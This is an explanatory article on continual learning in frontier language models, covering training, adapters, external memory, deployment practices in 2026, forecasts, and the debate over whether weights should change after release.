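# Continual learning and online weight updates in frontier language models

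## What stays fixed and what can change in a deployed language model

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge or skills over a sequence of experiences while keeping the old. People do it constantly, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do very little of it in the everyday sense. A developer trains a model, fixes the numbers inside it, and serves the same version to everyone until the next release. Since about 2024, a growing body of research has looked for ways to keep changing those numbers after release. Whether frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) will ever work like that is disputed, and part of the dispute is over what counts as learning. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has in a sense learned something, but the change is in a database outside the model.

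### How training sets the weights

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, each weight controls how strongly one artificial neuron influences another, and all of them start out random.

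Training changes the weights in small increments, or gradient steps. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records for each weight how much a slight increase would raise the loss. The program moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

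Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss on the current batch, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

The stages of training repeat this step and differ mainly in where the loss comes from. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and most of its knowledge of language and facts comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

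The loss in the formula covers only the current batch, and no other term protects what the model learned from earlier ones. Training on new material can therefore cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities. This is the main technical obstacle to changing a model's weights after release, and it has had a name since McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, according to the blog post *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*.

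A developer can also leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a large weight matrix W with W + BA, keeps W fixed, and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

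### From training to release

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) summarizes the life of today's models in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. To freeze a model, the developer stops updating its weights and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. Testers evaluate that checkpoint, and the same checkpoint is then supposed to answer users.

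A deployed language model computes probabilities from input text without changing its weights. Praise in a chat doesn't change them either, though the developer may well use it later to fine-tune a new version, which it can then evaluate and release. Because training and use happen in separate stages, a model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a cutoff of September 2024, which conversations with users don't change.

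An online weight update changes a model's weights during deployment, using data that arrives in use. Training and deployment would no longer alternate, and the model in its sixth month of use would differ from the one that testers examined. Continual fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model in successive rounds, is a smaller change because it fits the present sequence as long as each round ends in a new frozen checkpoint and a new evaluation.

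### Four places to keep a correction

The Initiative illustrates its argument with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections. A variant of this example helps distinguish the places where a correction can be stored. Suppose a company's programmers follow an unwritten rule that tests of the payment code must run against a shared copy of the database, never a mock (a stand-in that returns canned answers), because a mock once hid a serious bug. The assistant writes a test with a mock, and a programmer rejects it and explains why.

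At a minimum, the explanation stays in the context, the text that the model can read while it produces an answer, so the assistant writes payment tests the company's way for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or experience in the context while its weights stay unchanged. According to Transformer, OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. Context windows have grown a great deal since then. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had a window of roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. A frozen model with no other help is stateless, so when the session ends, it carries nothing into the next one unless someone supplies the earlier text again.

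The software around the model can supply this information by saving a note ("payment tests: shared database, no mocks") and putting it back into the context whenever someone opens the project. Notes, summaries and similar records kept outside the model are called external memory. Claude's memory of past chats works this way, as does retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection or the web and adds what it finds to the context. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats such notes as functionally the same as compaction, the summary a model writes when its context window fills up so that it can keep working. In both cases, one instance of the model compresses its experience into text and a later instance reads it. The assistant will follow the testing rule only if the software adds the right note to the context and the model acts on it.

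The company might instead gather a few hundred of its accepted and rejected tests and train an adapter on them. Its server applies the adapter to the company's requests, and the assistant then favours the shared database without a note in the context. Other customers use the same base weights without the adapter, so nothing changes for them. A single correction would rarely be enough to train the adapter, so somebody first has to turn the rule into training examples.

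The remaining option is to change the base weights. The developer would train the model on its deployment experience, the record of its attempts, outcomes and user reactions in real use, which would include this company's correction among millions of others. Every user would then get the updated model, but many firms prefer mocks because they run fast, and their corrections would contradict this company's. The model would probably learn a compromise that suits nobody especially well, or not learn the rule at all, unless training also teaches it to work out which company's conventions apply.

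| Where the rule sits | When a change usually arrives | Who usually gets it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Within a session | One user | Start a new session |
| External memory | Between sessions | One user or organisation | Edit or delete the note |
| Adapter | Between sessions, after a training run | One user or organisation | Unload the adapter |
| Base weights | Between releases | All users | Restore an earlier checkpoint, losing everything learned since |

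Restoring a checkpoint undoes every weight update made since it was saved, including the useful ones. Removing only what the model learned from one unwanted update would be more precise, but the Initiative points out that nobody knows how to do that reliably.

The table includes the word "usually" because place, time scale and scope can vary independently. For example, a developer's standing instructions are context, but they go into every conversation and so reach all users. Web search is external memory available to everybody. An online update could in principle alter the base weights every hour, for one customer or for all of them.

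Weights can even change within a session. Test-time training updates some weights on the input or task at hand and usually discards the change afterwards. A coding assistant that used it would take a few gradient steps on the company's own code before writing the test, then return to its original weights. Test-time compute, despite the similar name, means using extra computation to produce an answer, typically by generating a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before the final text. A model might reason about one payment test for ten minutes and thousands of tokens, which would add to its context but leave its weights unchanged.

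### Frontier models in December 2026

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any general-purpose frontier model updates its weights from use. In November, *AI #195*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, listed the newest models as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. These came out as separate releases under new names.

Anthropic has made the firmest written commitment. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID (the name that a customer's software puts in its requests), and it releases updated versions under new IDs. Anthropic can still change the systems around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities). It warns that such changes occasionally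 produce small differences in behaviour even though the weights stay the same.

OpenAI and Google promise somewhat less. In its documentation for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offers snapshots that lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent", which implies fixed weights but doesn't explicitly promise them. Google writes that stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and it switches its "latest" names to a new model at every release. It also automatically redirects requests for the deprecated gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. A customer can therefore get different weights under the same name without changing any code. In these cases, one frozen model has replaced another, and neither has learned from the customer. If a model behaves differently this week, it is reasonable to suspect a redirected name or a new classifier before suspecting learning.

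Releases come quickly enough to look like continuous change from the outside. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI schedules the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 for shutdown on December 11, 2026 and directs its users to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same page also lists versions numbered 5.1 to 5.5. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* says that post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) is repeated every few weeks, and classes this as release cadence, not continual learning.

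OpenAI is making it harder for customers to change weights themselves. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new users on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on. According to Transformer, Google still let customers adapt Gemini with LoRA at the start of 2026.

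Memory features are the most likely source of confusion. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) advertises "Active Memory", the ability to carry what matters to a user across conversations. Stored notes would be enough to provide this, so the feature alone is not evidence that the model's weights change.

Outside commentators agree. S&P Global (2026), a financial research company, called it a common misperception that generative AI learns on the job, since most deployed systems do not update their weights during inference (while answering). *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* goes further, stating that no one ships true online weight updates from user data at scale, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar claim about frontier models. These are informed opinions rather than audits, and they are qualified in ways that allow for narrower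 products that developers do retrain on live use.

The developers' own documents are also incomplete. They come from three companies, not including xAI or DeepSeek, and cover models that other firms' software calls directly, not what happens behind consumer apps. In January 2026 the Initiative complained that companies reveal little about the frequency of their updates. It could write only that they "might" collect feedback and fine-tune on it, so it is hard to judge from outside how much deployment experience goes into each new release.

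Two research results from November 2026 can sound like exceptions. Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small language model by directly editing the small model's weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the edit changed 0.016% of the small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The flaw was a known bug, and the models Astra worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* noted.

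Two weeks later, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors posted a preprint in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited those weights. In each session, the model received its weights and a set of graded answers to practice maths problems. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported under that protocol. The Rio Times found no independent replication. Neither experiment involved learning from use. Astra carried out a one-off repair on another model, and every session in the preprint started from the original weights, so no gain could build on an earlier one.

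## The case that frozen weights are a passing stage

Several well-known researchers expect frontier models to eventually keep learning after release. Their reasoning is roughly as follows. Most valuable work depends on knowledge that people pick up on the job and rarely write down. A context window can hold only part of that knowledge, and the model has to reprocess that part at every use. Weights can hold far more, and training can give a model concepts it didn't have before. A developer whose models kept learning after release would therefore have something its competitors lacked, so developers will keep trying until one succeeds. These steps come from different people, who agree that models will keep learning much more than they agree on when or how.

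### Knowledge gained on the job

In a widely read June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued for the first step. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to clean up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These short language tasks should suit a language model, but he scored the models 5 out of 10. It bothered him more that they stayed at that level. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked, and he had no way of getting a model to do the same.

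Patel compares the situation to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes notes for the next student, who reads them and tries without having practiced. Nobody will learn to play Charlie Parker from the notes, however good they become. Patel thinks users of language models are stuck in this teacher's position because they can only revise the instructions. Automatic summaries are of limited help. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

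Fine-tuning a model for each task is possible, but in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that it is not a substitute for continual learning. At a dinner, a biologist mentioned that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel replies that no employer wants to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a new colleague would learn both from a few remarks. He also argues that developers would have little reason to pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use a browser or Excel if they expected models to learn such things at work before long. He concedes that it is efficient to teach common tools once,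 during training, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

Patel's own experience complicates the saxophone analogy, though. When he rewrites a model's bad paragraphs and shows it the result, its suggestions improve within the session, and he credits it with a "subtle understanding" of his style that disappears when the session ends. The examples in the context had evidently conveyed some tacit knowledge, which was lost when the session closed or when a description replaced the examples. Software that saved the rewritten paragraphs might preserve much of that knowledge, whereas a saxophone student can't acquire the physical skill from a record of another student's playing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised a different objection in a comment on the essay. He thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning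 would probably handle the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy feature. Patel convincingly describes what users can't get from current models, but he would need a further argument to show that only changing weights could provide it.

### What weights offer that context does not

That further argument is partly about size. Several developers offer context windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer. An assistant that worked through 50 sessions a day at 20,000 tokens each would generate a million tokens of experience daily, or about 125 million in six months of working days. A two-million-token window could hold less than 2% of that record, and a person or program would have to choose what to include before anyone knew what the next task would need.

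Context also uses computing resources on every request. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of n tokens takes roughly n²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples this part of the work. Providers can store intermediate results and reuse them, but they then have to keep those results in memory and read them for every new token. Including a 50,000-token company handbook in 1,000 requests a day adds 50 million tokens a day, not counting the questions themselves. Knowledge in the weights doesn't lengthen the prompt, although putting it there takes resources too.

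Pretraining, by comparison, trains the weights on trillions of tokens. That number somewhat overstates the weights' advantage, because a model keeps its training text in a compressed and sometimes unreliable form but can copy from its context word for word.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the more ambitious claim that changing weights produces a different kind of learning. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the host suggested that assistants already learn through memories and in-context learning. Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." He is impressed by the new concepts a language model forms during training, and he sees no reason for that to happen only once. His former student Khurram Javed gave a human example. People who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, can't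 walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing the foundation of a skill that had worked for decades.

Supporters suspect that in-context learning can't do anything comparable, because it only recombines concepts that training has already put in the weights. This is plausible, but it's unclear how many jobs require new concepts. A newly hired accountant mostly has to learn which clients pay late, who approves what and how the firm formats its spreadsheets, and can do so with concepts they already have.

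Sutton and Javed also argue that larger training runs won't solve the problem, based on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, and the agent will do better if it can keep adjusting that knowledge to the part of the world it is in. In their view, artificial training data doesn't help much, because the program that generates it is itself a small world. If they are right, some adaptation after release will always be useful, but the hypothesis doesn't determine where it should take place. Javed accepts that some of it can take place in the context and insists only that the weights must be able to change too.

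### Learning from experience, and who directs it

Sutton had already made a broader case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. According to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*, it is a preprint of a chapter for a forthcoming MIT Press book, and Silver repeated its main idea to WIRED in April 2026. As TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* summarizes it, the era of simulation produced AlphaGo, the era of human data produced GPT-3, and the era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Chatbots work in short episodes, and Silver and Sutton complain that "little or no information carries over from one episode to the next", as quoted in Jikguard's *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit*. They want agents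 to have long, continuous streams of experience instead.

Much of this argument is about where training data comes from, and a developer could accept that part and still freeze the weights. The developer could let an agent gather years of simulated experience, train on all of it, and then freeze and release the model. Only the continuous streams require learning after release, and notes could in principle store some of what the model learns from them.

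*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, is more specific about what is missing. It divides animal learning into two systems. System A learns from observation. Newborns, for example, can tell apart the sounds of many languages, and between six and twelve months they get better at distinguishing those of their own language and worse at the rest, without instruction. System B learns from action, as when a toddler learns to walk by trying and falling. Each system makes up for a weakness in the other. A learner that only observes has no way to decide what data it needs and has trouble telling correlation from causation. Learning from action alone takes enormous numbers of attempts, which a good model of the world can reduce.

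A third component, System M (for meta-control), controls when each of the other two learns. It monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and uses them to select which data to learn from, whether to explore or act, and when to replay old memories. Language models already have rough counterparts of the first two components, since pretraining is learning from observation and reinforcement learning is learning from action. But engineers do the work of System M by selecting the data, moving the model from one stage to the next and checking the results.

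On this account, frozen weights are a symptom of a larger problem, which is that models don't direct their own learning. Updating a model's weights every night on data chosen by engineers would not fix that. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, similarly told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data, figure out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the answer without overwriting old memories.

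Dupoux and colleagues propose to build all three systems with two nested loops. The inner loop is one simulated lifetime, in which a fixed M directs the updates to A and B as they interact with an environment:

A_next, B_next = Update(M, A, B, environment)

The outer loop, which stands in for evolution, adjusts the starting settings of all three systems to improve a score measured over a whole lifetime. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, so they expect it to need millions of lifetimes. They offer this as an untested blueprint and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away".

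### Synapses and weights

Humans are the usual example of what all these people want to build. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a human being "is not an AGI", because humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He said evolution might explain why people see and move so well, but mathematics and coding are too recent for it to have prepared people for them. He inferred that people have a better way of learning, and took their existence as proof that such learning is possible. He added that human neurons may do more computation than people generally think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

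Human learning proves that a physical system can learn quickly and robustly for decades, but it doesn't prove that a different system must change the same parts. So although people learn by changing the synapses that connect their neurons, and weights are the artificial version of synapses, it doesn't follow that machines must change their weights. A language model can hold a million tokens verbatim and give every copy of itself the same notes. A person can do neither, so a model may not need to store things the way a person does. The brain also has parts that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly, and someone who favours external memory could say that it already does the job of the hippocampus. The hippocampus stores memories in synapses too, but that doesn't show that a machine has to store them in weights.

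The people quoted here mostly avoid this mistake. Dupoux and colleagues describe their design as inspired by natural intelligence but "not strictly bound to replicate it", and Sutton told Sequoia Capital that animal learning is an inspiration, not a constraint. To show that weights must change, one would need to find tasks on which a model with good notes keeps failing but the same model with updated weights succeeds.

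### The reward for closing the gap

The last step of the argument is commercial. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an August 2026 essay by Patel, describes several ways developers would profit from models that learn from use. The best model would attract the most demanding work, learn from it and pull further ahead. Customers can now switch easily, and a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Switching would become harder if models learned on the job, because it would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a new one. Developers would also want to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, Anthropic would have lost four months of experience by waiting. Patel expects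 developers to subsidize customers who let the model learn from their sessions, and perhaps to deny their best models to those who refuse.

Eight months earlier, Patel had been more sceptical about the size of the prize. He argued that rivals would soon copy any visible success, and that the first thousand consulting agents would learn a great deal from their work but the next thousand much less. He also noted that previous supposed flywheels, such as user engagement with chatbots, had done very little to reduce competition. Even a smaller prize would give companies a reason to adopt a method that works, but there may not be one for some time.

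Some founders are betting that frozen weights are a passing stage. Sutton and Javed started Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their eventual target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current technology but may be feasible in five to ten years. Sutskever imagines SSI's product as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. He said that SSI had raised $3 billion, and declined to discuss the learning principle he has in mind. These are plans, and the founders have money at stake. Sutton mentioned in an interview that he had talked with his hosts, who are venture capitalists, about investing that day.

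### Forecasts and the one that has come due

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by Transformer | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Sutton, on the Sequoia Capital podcast | Far better continual learning in deep networks | A hope for "the next couple years" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment for the Dwarkesh Podcast | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 50% by the end of 2028 |
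| Patel, in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast | The same | 50% by 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Developers release something they call continual learning | Probably 2026 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | Perhaps 5 to 10 years later |
| Dupoux and colleagues | Fully autonomous learning of broad scope | Probably decades |

These forecasts are closer together than they look, because they are about different events. Kokotajlo and Patel do disagree about the same event, because they expect different things from automated AI research. Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI systems to take over much of that research and speed it up. In his scenario, developers start with a crude method, adding a fine-tuning run every week and later every day, partly on data from real work, and better methods follow. Patel finds it very implausible that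 an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

They also disagree about the method. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning could already work much as human learning does, and that current models are just worse at judging whether they have done well and at learning a lot from each attempt. He estimates that a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10²³ computing operations, at a time when training runs were heading for 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. A machine that learned as much as a person does from a similar amount of computation would therefore be vastly superhuman almost at once. He expects developers to get by with less efficient learning and far more data, and thinks it quite plausible that better continual learning will come mainly from improving in-context learning. Javed sees "absolutely an algorithmic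 gap". Updating a model on one example at a time causes catastrophic forgetting, and he doesn't think his and Sutton's remedy can be added to an existing model. They would train a new one from scratch, so that it learns how to learn along with everything else.

The most optimistic view is that there is already a continual learning overhang, meaning unused potential that a modest advance could release. Models have immense knowledge in their weights and learn quickly within their context, but they lack a way to transfer what they learn in context into their weights. Research designs such as Titans and Hope have started to provide one, and if it works at full scale, models could improve abruptly. There is little evidence for this so far. According to Transformer, the Hope models have 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Hope's lead author,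 Ali Behrouz, said that it might be enough for continual learning but that he doubted it.

Douglas's forecast has little time left to come true. It went further than a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the problem may be easier than it seems, but the quoted wording doesn't define "satisfying". If stored notes count, Douglas was arguably right, but Claude already kept such notes when Transformer quoted the forecast in January 2026, so he would have to have meant a marked improvement in them. If only weight updates from use count, no frontier model is known to make them. In August, the Dwarkesh Podcast essay still described continual learning as a future development and criticized the need for models to "write Markdown files from session to session".

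Narrower products make the result less clear-cut. Javed counts the autocomplete model of Cursor, an AI code editor, as real continual learning because the company retrains it on what users do. He also considers this way of learning inefficient, since it pools everyone's data and users can't teach their own copies. For frontier models, the forecast looks wrong unless a developer has succeeded and kept quiet about it. That counts against the most optimistic date but not against Patel's date of 2032. His milder prediction for 2026 is difficult to score because the closest product described earlier is Meta's Active Memory, which Meta calls memory.

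## The case that developers will keep weights frozen

People who expect weights to stay frozen make two claims, often without separating them. The first is that updating weights after release is unnecessary, because long contexts, external memory and frequent new models can achieve the same results. The second is that updating them is undesirable, because developers can test, support and vouch for a fixed model more easily than a changing one. Either claim can be true without the other. Developers have no reason to take the risks of changing the weights if these alternatives work as well as training, but they may decide to take them if the alternatives work much worse.

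### How notes can stand in for training

The simplest substitute for a weight update is a memory file, a text document that the software puts into the context at the start of every session. Programmers who use Claude Code can keep a file called CLAUDE.md with a project's standing instructions and the locations of longer documents, which the model opens when it needs them. The payment-testing rule from the earlier example would take one line, perhaps with a pointer to a description of the bug that led to it. Every line uses context in every session, even when it isn't relevant, so the file has to stay short.

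Retrieval lets a model use a store that is too big to load, because only the best few search results go into the context. BM25, a common keyword search method, ranks documents by giving each one points for the query words it contains, with more points for rare words and fewer if the document is long. Keyword search can easily miss relevant notes that use different words. For example, a query about "test stubs" would not find a note that only mentions mocks.

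When a single task outgrows the context window, compaction lets the model continue from its own summary. Anything the summary omits is lost unless the software saved it elsewhere. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites work by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some constraints on the model's behaviour. Patel's complaint about Claude Code's summaries is a small example of the same problem.

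Products already combine these methods. Claude and ChatGPT both write notes about their users, although many of ChatGPT's early notes were irrelevant. Models also have to learn when to ignore a note, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tends to bring up its notes where they don't belong. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI announced Dots, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes as an always-on agent based on GPT-6 Astra. An agent that runs for months will accumulate the kind of experience that Patel wants models to learn from. OpenAI doesn't let customers fine-tune Astra, so Dots presumably stores what it learns about a user as text.

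Some people think that better versions of these tools would be enough, and call the result "prosaic continual learning". After each task, the model would write a few short notes to load every time, plus detailed documentation to look up on disk when needed. Part of the appeal is that a month of one assistant's work is very little data to fine-tune on, while a single sentence in the context can change what the model does next.

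The notes have to fit in the context window. Suppose a model has a million-token window and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If most of the notes just point to documentation and the total is 1,000 tokens a day, that half fills up in 500 days. A newer model could then take over the notes and condense them.

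Writing good notes is harder than it sounds, because the model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know. Developers could train this ability with reinforcement learning. The model would do a task and write notes, fresh copies would attempt n further tasks with those notes, and the reward would be something like

R = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)/n − λL

where Sᵢ is a copy's score on the i-th task, L is the length of the notes, and λ sets the penalty for length. Most of the further tasks would resemble the original, but a few would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to leave its notes alone. This is a sketch rather than a tested method. It would change the weights, but only before release, and the released model would stay frozen.

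### An experiment with bank agents

In July 2026 Tablan and colleagues reported an experiment on whether frozen models could learn from the feedback that ordinary work produces. They had AI agents handle customer service for a bank, using tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Another language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the bank's database in the right state. The agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents with BM25. The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times under each condition.

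In the baseline condition, the agent kept nothing between attempts. In the "experience" condition, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and then wrote a note. If it had failed, it could record only what to avoid, since it didn't know the right answer. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, and the software showed where its actions had differed. Each note was a rule of the form "when the customer's situation is this, then do that", filed under the question a future agent would probably ask. On later attempts, the agent had to search for the notes itself.

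The main agent was Mistral Large, an open-weights model that a company could run on its own servers. The study repeated the baseline and instruction conditions with Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. In a further test, each model read the notes the other had written from corrections.

| Model | Notes available | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
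| Mistral Large | Its own, from success or failure | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Sonnet 5's | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's | 31.4% | 46 |

The improvement came between attempts, as expected if the notes caused it. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 tasks solved on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, and Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. The baselines stayed flat. Notes also transferred between models from different companies, and Mistral Large with Sonnet 5's notes did slightly better than Sonnet 5 without notes.

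But the agent repeated the same 97 tasks each time, and the corrections gave it the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that it wasn't simply looking up answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently in each conversation and the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. That is fair, but the agent still improved only in situations it had already met. When it first attempted the later tasks, the store held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet its success rate on first attempts was about the same as the baseline's. The researchers think this is because each task depends on its own rule.

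Models also often failed tasks when they had the answer. Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempts, although it had received a correction after every earlier failure. It might not have found the right note, or one rule might not have been enough for a task with several decisions. After succeeding with the help of corrections, it failed the same task on the next attempt about a third of the time, compared with about a sixth for Sonnet 5.

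Another reason for caution is that Tablan and his co-authors work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. They also ran each condition only once, and the feedback was always correct and immediate, which a real bank could not count on. The experiment had no condition in which the weights changed, so it shows that notes can help but not whether training would have helped more.

### A new model every seven weeks

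Notes give a model information, but they don't make it more capable in general. On the prosaic view, general capability gains come from the next model. OpenAI went through ten version numbers between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, about one every seven weeks. At the start of October 2026, one issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced but not yet made generally available.

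A new version of a model can work better for a customer without having learned anything from that customer. In June 2025 Patel gave language models 5 out of 10 on his podcast tasks, and in February 2026 he said they might rate 7 out of 10 at picking clips from a transcript. These are one person's impressions of slightly different tasks, but the models had clearly improved for him even though he still couldn't teach them himself.

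Even a newly released model can be months out of date. GPT-5's knowledge ended 11 months before its release. A new model also won't know a company's testing rule unless somebody supplies it, so frequent releases can substitute for continual learning only in combination with notes. Notes are easier to move to a new model than customized weights, because a company can supply them on the day of release but would have to retrain an adapter made for the old model.

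If the gap between releases shrank from seven weeks to a day, and each version was trained on the previous day's use, the result would be hard to distinguish from continual learning. The developer would be updating weights from live use, with a brief freeze before each release, so people who expect weights to keep changing could reasonably say they were right.

### Amodei on whether it is necessary

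Dario Amodei runs the company with the firmest written commitment to fixed weights, and he has also been one of the more prominent people to doubt that AI needs continual learning. In a Big Technology Podcast interview released on July 30, 2025, he said that ten million Nobel-winning biologists who could no longer absorb new information would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He thought longer contexts would fill many of the remaining gaps, and that nothing in machine learning prevented a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime.

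He also mentioned methods that would update the weights, including an inner loop in which an agent learns within an episode and an outer loop in which it learns across episodes. He said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning overcame it. He saw "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was likewise "not as difficult as it seems".

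A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens, or 65 times the two-million-token windows that were among the largest available in January 2026. A standard transformer would make over 4,000 times as many comparisons between tokens to read it as it would to read two million tokens. Amodei called this a matter of "inference support", meaning the engineering needed to run the model, but it would take a great deal of engineering.

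In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei went further and questioned whether models needed on-the-job learning at all. He placed model learning and human learning on the same scale, with pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and what a person learns on the spot, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Because no stage matches a human one exactly, he wasn't alarmed that one human stage seems to be missing. He said broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and would certainly be enough for trillions of dollars in revenue.

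He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. But the first method he mentioned was a longer context. He used "continual learning" to mean a single model learning on the job, wherever the learning is stored, so his prediction could come true without any weights changing after release.

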